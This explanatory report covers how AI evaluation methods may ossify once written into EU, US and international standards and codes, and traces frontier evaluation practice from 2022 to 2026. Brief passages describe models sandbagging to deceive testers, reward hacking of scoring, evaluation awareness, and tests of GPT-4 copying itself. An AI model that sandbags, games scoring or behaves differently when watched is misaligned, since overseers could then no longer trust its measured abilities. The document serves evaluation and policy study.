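# Ossification of AI evaluation methods in technical standards

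## AI evaluations, technical standards and the risk of ossification

An AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, and governments want the results as evidence of whether it is safe. Since about 2023, regulators and standards bodies have been working out how to write evaluations into standards, codes of practice and laws, so that all developers test their models in comparable ways. But written rules change more slowly than research. This can lead to what is usually called ossification, in which a rule that names a particular test keeps it in use for years after researchers have found a better one.

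Article 55 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A protocol can't easily be both standardised and state of the art, because it has to stay the same for a while before many people can agree on it, and the state of the art in AI testing has kept changing.

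### The main kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The American bar exam can serve as one: a model's score can be compared with another model's score or with the human pass mark. OpenAI's GPT-4 made headlines by passing it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) use this case in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* as a reminder that passing the bar exam is different from practising law. Every benchmark has some gap like this between the score and the ability people care about.

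An agent task gives the model a goal and some tools and lets it work through many steps on its own. A tester might place the model in a practice computer network, tell it to fetch a file from a locked server, and check whether it got the file. The result depends a good deal on the set-up, including how long the model may run, what software it has, and how well its instructions are written. Elicitation means adjusting the set-up so that the model shows its full ability. If testers do this carelessly, the model can look much weaker than it is.

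In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for failures without a fixed list of questions. Someone might spend an afternoon trying to talk a shop's chatbot into giving out other customers' addresses, changing approach each time one fails. Tech Policy Press' *No Safety Without Standards* calls the approach exploratory because it aims to find hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

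A human uplift study measures whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers give one group of novices the model and the internet, and a second group the internet alone. They set both groups the same task, such as planning how to grow a harmless stand-in for a pathogen, and compare how far they get. OpenAI has studied whether GPT-4 makes information about known biological threats easier to obtain. Tech Policy Press presents that work as red teaming, although it addresses the same question as an uplift study. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) notes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses in AI and with those in other fields.

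A safeguards test checks the protections around a model. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes and added a filter to catch any that slip through. The tester sends several hundred disguised requests and counts how many succeed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body since renamed the AI Security Institute, put the effectiveness of safeguards on its research agenda alongside cyber, chemical and biological misuse.

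The categories overlap, since red teams often attack safeguards. For anyone drafting a standard, the important difference is how much of the procedure they can write down in advance. NIST uses "evaluation" as the broad term and "testing" for one kind of evaluation, which follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Running a benchmark therefore counts as testing, but improvised red teaming does not.

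### Documents that can codify a method

A codified method is a test method written into a standard, code of practice, guideline or law. The European Union's regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The documents in this table differ mainly in what a firm gains by following them.

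| Document | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | Expert committees at a recognised body, such as ISO internationally or CEN in Europe | Voluntary, unless a law or contract demands it |
| Technical specification | Often the same bodies, as a lighter document for subjects still in development | Voluntary; a firm can offer it as evidence |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the European Commission's request | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites it |
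| Common specification | The Commission itself, if harmonised standards are late or inadequate | Gives the same presumption; a firm that departs from it must justify an equivalent solution |
| Code of practice | Under the AI Act, experts and interested parties whom the EU's AI Office brings together | Voluntary; a firm can rely on it to show compliance, without a presumption |
| Official guideline | A public authority, such as NIST or the Commission | Advice; it may show how an authority reads the law |

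In Europe, harmonised standards get their legal force mainly from the presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The EU AI Act's *Article 40* extends this scheme to AI by presuming that a system or model that conforms to a cited harmonised standard meets the legal requirements which that standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this moves the burden of proof from the provider, which would otherwise have to show that it has complied, to the authority, which must show non-compliance if it doubts the provider.

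People tend to overlook the citation step. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, points out that a harmonised standard has no special status until the Official Journal cites it, and that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The Commission reviews standards before citation to guard against this. Smith also explains that if a cited standard makes another document indispensable to one of its requirements (a "normative reference"), following that document becomes part of the route to compliance. A test written by a different committee can therefore gain legal weight, less visibly, through one line in a cited standard.

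A firm may use its own methods instead. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. This takes more work and the outcome is less certain, so voluntary documents come to shape what nearly every firm does.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is currently the relevant document for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission has not yet requested a harmonised standard for these models.

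### From research paper to legal requirement

No test of a general-purpose model has yet completed the whole route, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a university group publishes a paper with forty practice networks for a model to break into. The model gets one hour per network and a set list of hacking tools, and its score is the share of networks it breaches. At this stage, every part of the test can still change. Another lab adds ten networks, somebody else raises the limit to eight hours, and a critic who thinks the tools are poor publishes a variant with better ones.

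Once developers start to report their scores on a test, it is already somewhat harder to change, because old and new scores are comparable only if the test stays the same. But nothing obliges anyone to keep it.

Next, someone proposes the test for standardisation. In the United States, NIST is piloting a process it calls "zero drafts", in which it publishes a concept paper, collects comments, writes and revises a draft, and submits the result to a standards organisation as a proposal. The organisation's own committees then decide what to do with it. NIST does not expect to maintain its testing draft after handing it over, and says it will have no more influence on the outcome than a typical contributor. In the invented case, the committee copies the one-hour limit and the list of tools into a clause, its members vote, and the organisation publishes the standard. **The content first becomes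 fixed at this point.** Before then, someone could have persuaded the committee in a meeting to change the limit from one hour to eight, but now the change requires an amendment or a new edition, with its own drafting and vote.

If the standard answers a Commission request, the Commission then checks the text against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, with an annex that matches legal requirements to clauses. Citation fixes the content a second time, now in law, because the presumption attaches to the edition cited. If the committee later publishes a better edition, the Commission has to review and cite that one too, and Smith says citation usually comes months or even years after publication. The university group may have dropped the one-hour limit long before then, but its new paper doesn't change what earns the presumption.

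The more detail the committee wrote into the standard, the more gets frozen. It could have asked testers to give the model enough time to show its full ability, without giving a number. The Code of Practice takes this approach to elicitation. As quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and lists tools, fine-tuning and extra computing time as examples.

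### What counts as ossification

Ossification occurs when a codified method stays in use after better ones exist because a rule requires it. The forty-network test ossifies if researchers know that eight-hour runs expose abilities that one-hour runs miss, but firms keep using one-hour runs because the standard specifies them. If models breach all forty networks and everyone moves to a harder set, the old benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish between models, but this does no harm because the benchmark has been replaced. A lab that keeps an old benchmark out of habit is not an example of ossification either, since no rule prevents it from switching.

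Some tests are bad from the start. If all forty networks had the same flaw, for example, the score only ever measured whether a model could exploit that flaw. A schedule for revising the test would not have helped in the first year. The test needed better checking before anyone adopted it.

A vague rule has a different problem. A rule such as "Providers shall test cyber capabilities appropriately" names no method that could go out of date, but a provider can run almost any test and claim to have complied. Drafters can fix this by adding detail, but that detail can ossify, so reducing one problem usually makes the other worse.

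A test can also be sound and current but unenforced, so that firms run it on an earlier version of the model or report a score that no one checks. Replacing the test would not fix either problem.

Real cases mix these faults. A committee that codifies an immature method is likely to write mistakes into the standard and also to see the method overtaken soon. Someone who finds the test useless ten years later may struggle to tell which fault was responsible. A convincing case for ossification needs evidence that a better method was available at the time and that the rule, rather than cost or habit, kept the old one in place.

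### Who raised the worry

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, warns that "Premature government action could risk ossification", but still argues for regulation of the most capable models. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted early investment in standards and evaluation methods, and requirements that technically informed people would update regularly. The paper gives the warning in a single sentence, with no example.

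In the US, meanwhile, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called on NIST to develop "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", as quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Nine months later, NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) sorted topics into three tiers by how much the world needed a standard, how much international involvement and prompt delivery would help, and whether the science could support one.

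- **Urgently needed and ready:** terminology, methods and metrics for testing, risk management, security and privacy, incident response, and several others.
- **Needed, but requiring more scientific work first:** measuring the energy that models consume, procedures for assessing conformity with other standards, and datasets for testing and evaluation.
- **Needed, but requiring significant foundational work:** techniques for explaining how a model reaches its outputs, and ways of combining human and AI decision-making.

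NIST placed testing methods in its top tier, but it considered only some of them mature, such as general methods for checking that a test measures what it is supposed to, and tests for bias. It said that further work might be needed before standardizing protocols for red teaming or for studying effects on people in realistic settings. It said the same about measuring how well interventions reduce risk and determining which approaches work best for safety risks. Red teaming, uplift studies and tests of safeguards more or less fall within those exceptions. NIST placed the datasets that benchmarks depend on one tier lower, because people need to agree on what to test and how before they can settle on a dataset.

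NIST's reason was that a standard written ahead of the science may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". That describes a test that is bad from the start, which becomes an ossification risk only if early rules are also hard to undo, as Anderljung and colleagues argued. The tiers also rest on qualitative judgement, and NIST said they might need reassessing.

NIST's approach has changed little so far. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) reissued the agency's earlier plan with minor editorial changes. Three months later, in the outline of its testing draft, NIST declined to specify technical methods because "the field is developing too rapidly". It still listed that draft as an outline at the end of July 2026. A separate NIST framework, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026),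 helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. The think tank IAPS (2024) had similarly recommended that evaluation guidelines focus on outcomes rather than specific technical methods.

Another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), drew a different conclusion from this immaturity. In *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024), it agreed that common evaluation methods needed more research, and reasoned that this made developing standards critical.

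Those who want tests codified now think waiting is riskier. The industry group M3AAWG asked NIST for red-teaming standards, and *Developments Toward Standardizing AI Red Teaming*, a briefing from the law firm Fenwick, points out that inconsistent practice makes it harder to compare the safety of different systems. Until tests are codified, the companies that build and sell the models keep much of the control over which tests are used, and Abdu and Jacobs observe that these companies also use evaluations as marketing.

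## What standards and codes now say about testing AI

By December 2026, standards bodies and governments had published a good deal about testing AI, but very little of it specifies which tests developers should run. Some texts require firms to have a testing procedure but let them decide what it contains. Others describe the qualities of a good test or require firms to publish their results. Few name a test or describe one so narrowly that a newer test wouldn't qualify, so most can't ossify a method as written. A few could, and several are still drafts that may become more specific.

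### European standards for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a machine. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. So far one standard, EN 18286, has reached the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 12 July 2026 as its adoption date and 14 October as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard.

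EN 18286 covers quality management systems, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records a firm uses to control its work. Article 17 of the AI Act requires such a system to include procedures for testing before, during and after development, and to state how often the firm will carry them out. A firm that sells CV-screening software, for example, would have to write down who tests each release, how often, and what happens when a release fails. But it could choose its own test, so it could keep a poor one or rewrite its procedure to adopt a better one without waiting for a committee.

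As of 21 October, the European Parliament's researchers listed the other requested standards as still under development. According to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the responsible committee has published 18 standards and is developing 35 more. The 18 include a standard on the competence of AI ethicists and technical reports on subjects like environmental sustainability, so the count is a poor measure of how far test methods are now fixed.

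CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for comment in May, has a clause of about three pages on testing. It covers test plans, testing in real-world conditions, monitoring and reports. Providers would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. Two makers of similar CV-screening tools could therefore set different error limits and both conform, provided each had taken account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

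The same draft uses standard wording for references to other documents. When a reference is dated, "only the edition cited applies", whereas an undated reference follows the latest edition. The draft's one normative reference is to a companion standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and it is dated, with a placeholder for the year. This does not affect any test. But if a later standard cited a test specification by date, firms that wanted the benefit of the standard would have to use the cited edition, even after a newer one came out, until someone amended the reference.

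The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is more specific. Its clause on testing has separate headings for:

- resistance to poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data or a pre-trained component;
- adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- exploitation of the model or algorithm;
- composite and red-team tests.

Other headings cover acceptance criteria and what the tester should assume the attacker knows. All of this takes up less than four pages, which leaves little room for step-by-step procedures. The introduction also lets providers substitute other measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. The draft has no normative references, so it can't give legal weight to any outside test.

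This draft could lock in a list of attacks. The part on protective measures has five subclauses on data poisoning, from prevention to control, and treats the other traditional categories in much the same way. Threats related to generative AI, including large language models, share a single subclause of about a page. A firm building a system on a language model might focus its testing on the attacks the standard covers in most detail, even if attackers mostly use others. The text can still change before publication, which is planned for January 2027 according to the catalogue entry.

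A metric or a pass mark would most naturally go in the accuracy standard, which is at an earlier stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on accuracy. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, this part will contain requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. One accuracy metric seems unlikely to suit both exam marking and medical imaging, so the committee may well settle for rules on how to choose a metric. The structure of the series also seems to be changing. The May risk management draft groups transparency with logging and human oversight in part 1, while CEN-CENELEC now also lists a part 2 on transparency alone. The part on robustness was also still in preparation.

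There is now more time to finish these standards than the original Act allowed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), of 8 July, usually called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the AI Act to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI within regulated products. The European Parliament gives the late standards as one reason. So even EN 18286 offers a presumption of conformity with requirements that providers don't yet have to meet.

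Most recently, on 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Limited access to drafts makes bad test clauses harder to catch. The catalogue sells the full cybersecurity draft, so outside researchers who want to read its testing clause before it becomes final have to buy a copy or find one through a national standards body.

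### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

No standard has yet been requested for general-purpose models, so the rules for testing them come from the Code of Practice. These rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mainly in Appendix 3. Signatories must follow the appendix in the full risk assessment they carry out before placing a model on the market. Lighter checks during training, such as a quick automated benchmark, are exempt.

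The chapter lists benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies and several other methods as examples, and the provider chooses among them. The provider must also include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. The appendix has five parts.

A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the conditions of the test. Large enough samples help, and so does keeping the test questions out of the training data. A test has external validity if its result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. A test is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

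For the invented test with forty practice networks, a provider could show internal validity by running it several times with different prompts, and support external validity by documenting how the practice networks differ from those of a real company. If companies then changed how they defend their networks, the provider's case for external validity would weaken even though the test was unchanged. A requirement to show validity would therefore give the provider a reason to update the test.

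**Elicitation.** Providers must use techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that it deceives testers by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. At a minimum, testers must be able to draw out the model's capabilities as well as the people who might misuse it in the risk scenario, and the set-up must match the way the provider expects people to use the model, with equivalent tools for example. Both requirements change as people use and misuse models differently. If criminals start giving models eight hours and better hacking software, a one-hour test with basic tools no longer meets the first requirement.

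**Tests of mitigations.** A provider that relies on safeguards to judge a model acceptable must test them, and more rigorously the more its decision depends on them. This includes testing under attack, for instance by fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. The provider must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. There is no required success rate or number of attempts.

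The testing team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix gives three examples of suitable qualifications: a PhD or equivalent research or engineering experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The team must also have adequate computing power, staff, engineering support and access to the model, including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

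Testers must also have enough time, which the Code's appendix says should be at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That figure is only an example, and the duty is to allow as much time as the risk and the method need. A provider could still build its release schedule around 20 days and cite the Code if anyone objected. That would be too short for many uplift studies, where researchers have to recruit people and watch them work, and a future agent test might also need longer. The drafters dropped the numerical performance indicators that appeared in the Code's second draft, so this is one of the few remaining figures that relate to how testers work.

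**External evaluators.** Qualified evaluators independent of the provider must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second is for providers that searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone suitable. These providers must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

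This second exception, set out in Appendix 2, is where a benchmark score has the most legal effect in the Code. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a safe reference model, give or take a negligible margin, on light benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk. Minor increases don't count if they add no material risk. If both models score 97% on a saturated benchmark, the new one may be much more capable, but the comparison can't detect it, and the provider might skip external testing because the scores are equal.

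The Code has some protection against this. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, the provider must not foresee a materially different risk scenario, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think risk has materially increased. If the provider and the AI Office apply those conditions seriously, a saturated benchmark shouldn't be enough.

Providers must also report to the AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They must update the report when something materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, such as a development that materially improves "the state of the art of model evaluation methods". A better test can therefore be a reason to reassess a model already on the market.

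### ISO, NIST and the international network

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies for this field, are writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI systems. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification). Part 7 covers red teaming. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, covers how to assess the quality of systems that generate text from text prompts, so it is the closest to the tests people run on chatbots. A standard on general testing processes can outlast many benchmarks, but part 8's narrower subject leaves more room to specify particular procedures.

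European standards may also refer to international ones or adopt them whole, according to the European Commission. The recitals of the Safety and Security Chapter accept that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions. A part of the 42119 series could therefore affect what European firms do even though no EU body wrote it.

In the United States, NIST has drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Much of its approach reappears in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and Singapore. *Best Practice* is intended for third-party evaluators who run existing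 tests.

The advice is that evaluators should first define what they want to measure, then check whether a benchmark measures it and whether top models have already saturated it. Scoring should stay the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. If a second language model grades the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. They should also report any signs in the transcripts that the model can tell it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

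The most specific advice concerns elicitation. Evaluators shouldn't adjust their prompts on the same questions that they use for the final score, since that would be like practising on the exam paper. The Network suggests a handful of questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that leaves about 50 for the final result. If a model answers half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

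1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 points for all 200 questions. So the split guards against one error and adds to another. A footnote makes clear that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. If a standards committee copied the percentages into a requirement and left out the footnote, it would have codified a fairly poor rule for small benchmarks.

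The document leaves out red teaming and safeguards tests, agentic evaluations, uplift studies and tests of a model's propensities (how likely it is to behave in a certain way), though it refers readers elsewhere for some of these. The scope makes sense for new evaluators, who will probably start with automated tests, but it means that the most detailed shared guidance covers the tests that are easiest to automate. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score rather than what they want to know. Standards could repeat that bias if committees begin with the methods that are easiest to write down.

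### American law

Congress has not passed a law specifying how private developers must test general-purpose models, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and how they take account of national and international standards. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

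The developer picks the tests. It can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York State's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a broadly similar approach.

New York City specifies the testing method in much more detail, but for a narrower kind of AI. Since 2023 it has enforced a law requiring employers who use automated tools to screen candidates to have a recent independent bias audit. Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

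The rules set no pass mark, and employers publish the results. An auditor may add a better measure, such as one that checks whether equally able candidates get equal scores, but can't drop the ratio.

### Which texts could ossify a method

The table sorts the texts by what they mainly fix. Some of them fix more than one thing.

| Text | Status | Mainly fixes | Most specific point on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
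| EN 18286, quality management | Cited October 2026 | Process | The firm must have test procedures |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft | Process | Test plan and test reports |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Draft | Process | Kinds of attack to test for |
| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | In preparation | Not settled | Not settled |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | In use, voluntary | Quality of the test | 20 business days, as an example |
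| Code of Practice, Appendix 2 | In use, voluntary | Quality of the test | Benchmark scores no higher than a reference model's |
| Code of Practice, model reports | In use, voluntary | Disclosure | Five random samples per evaluation |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3 | Part 2 published in 2025 | Process | Ways to test, verify and validate |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Proposed by Singapore | Process | Assessing text-to-text systems |
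| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft guideline | Process | Steps for running automated benchmarks |
| Network best practice | Published July 2026, advisory | Process | 70–80% of questions for tuning |
| California's frontier AI act | In force | Disclosure | Summary of risk assessments |
| New York City's bias audit rules | In force | Named test | Ratio of selection rates |

Only the last row describes a method that a firm must use, and that method doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. It could ossify in the full sense, because employers would have to keep reporting the ratio even if researchers agreed on a better measure.

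EN 18286, the risk management draft and the California act are too general to tie a firm to a particular test. Most of Appendix 3 also lets providers change their tests, and an outdated test would usually count against them. The code could still keep outdated tests in use through the 20-day example and the benchmark comparison in Appendix 2, depending on how strictly the AI Office interprets the conditions around them.

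The cybersecurity draft poses an intermediate risk of ossification. It lets testers choose their procedures but could keep them focused on an old list of attacks. The accuracy standard and part 8 of the ISO series pose a larger risk, because their subjects lend themselves to metrics and fixed procedures. The Network's percentages have no legal force today, but they are precise enough for a committee to copy into a clause.

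## How frontier AI evaluation changed from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, a careful test of a language model mostly meant asking it many questions and marking the answers. By late 2026, it could mean giving the model tasks that would take a specialist a week. In between, evaluators replaced almost every concrete part of the procedure, usually because models had improved so much that the old version was no longer informative. Some general practices of good measurement lasted, and a standards committee could write those down with less risk that the standard would become outdated.

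### 2022: large sets of questions

BIG-bench is one of two projects that represent the best practice of 2022. Srivastava and colleagues published it that June, with 204 tasks from 450 contributors on subjects from linguistics to software development. They wanted breadth and difficulty because models were already reaching top scores on older tests. Each task file also included a "canary", a unique string that developers could search for to keep the questions out of their training data.

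HELM, from Liang and colleagues at Stanford, made models easier to compare. Developers had been choosing their own tests, so the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The Stanford team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised that figure to 96%. Besides accuracy, they measured properties such as bias and calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right).

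A competent evaluation at the time therefore used many questions, tested every model the same way and reported several metrics. It measured very little of what a model could do with tools.

### 2023: tests for dangerous capabilities

That gap mattered when OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the non-profit METR, wanted to know whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to new machines without human help. No benchmark tested this, so the team built a simple scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds back the results. The scaffold let GPT-4 run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself.

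OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's testing and risks, reported that the model was ineffective at replicating itself. But the testers had an early version that they couldn't fine-tune, and OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to some of the early version's limits. The scaffold was also basic, so a failure could reflect the set-up as much as the model. Much of the exercise was improvised, so other laboratories had no score to compare theirs with.

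### 2024: agent tasks and shared software

Evaluators then began to turn these exercises into fixed tasks that a computer could mark. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that human experts had also worked on in eight-hour attempts.

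Agent tasks need software to set up the practice computer, pass the model's commands to it and record what happens. METR wrote its own, Vivaria, in 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute released an open-source equivalent, Inspect, in 2024. METR (2026) later moved its own tests to Inspect, which was by then widely used. Shared software makes it much easier for a second tester to rerun a task with the same tools and limits.

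Automatic marking brought new errors, however. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, had tests that rejected working solutions. Scores also increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the projects during training, and a score of 40% on one set of tasks could not be compared with 40% on another.

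### 2025: time horizons

METR proposed a more general unit, the time a person needs to do the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

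METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate.
2. Testers choose a scaffold and fix problems on a small set of development tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set.
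3. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets the marks by exploiting the scoring without doing the task. They also check that the model had a large enough computing budget.
4. METR fits a curve that relates success to human time, and reads off the point where it crosses 50%.

The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The curve is logistic, and in a simple form the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

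P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1. It should succeed 80% of the time on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Actual results are lumpier. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

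The method only works if the set includes tasks that the model fails. Suppose a set's longest tasks are ten that take eight hours each. With β still at 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon should pass about 8.3 of them on average, and one with an 80-hour horizon about 9.1. The second model is far more capable, but chance could easily hide an expected difference of less than one task. To separate the two, METR would need tasks of 40 hours and more.

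METR's original 2025 analysis found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, released that year, had a horizon of two seconds, according to emptysqua.re's blog review of the research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. At that rate, any fixed set of tasks would eventually become too easy to measure further progress.

By 2025, a competent evaluation also involved more than measuring a model's time horizon. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), its testers used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of sandbagging and cheating before the model's release. They also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances to reduce the risk that the measured capabilities were misleading.

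### 2026: tasks of a week, and tasks without a clear answer

In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily reward-hack them.

The new set was already close to its limit. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within days, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and attributed its width to near-saturation. Understanding AI likewise wrote that METR struggled to put an upper bound on the model's ability because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). In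 May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and reported results on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models including GPT-6 Astra could now finish work that takes a person about a week. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had therefore needed to revise its tasks substantially twice in the 20 months after it introduced the measure.

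Human completion times are also less reliable for longer tasks. Timing a week-long task once takes an expert a week, and several experts may have to try before one succeeds. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and most human times in the November set were estimates.

METR also added tasks that are hard to grade automatically. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether they could use the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. But Claude Opus 5.5 came closer than the models of a year earlier, reaching what METR called "borderline above the bar". There are too few such tasks to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

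### How much weight a time horizon can bear

Several reanalyses in late 2026 suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's original analysis had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of the average, raised horizons by 28–47%.

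*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone setting a legal threshold would have to know which part of the scale it falls on.

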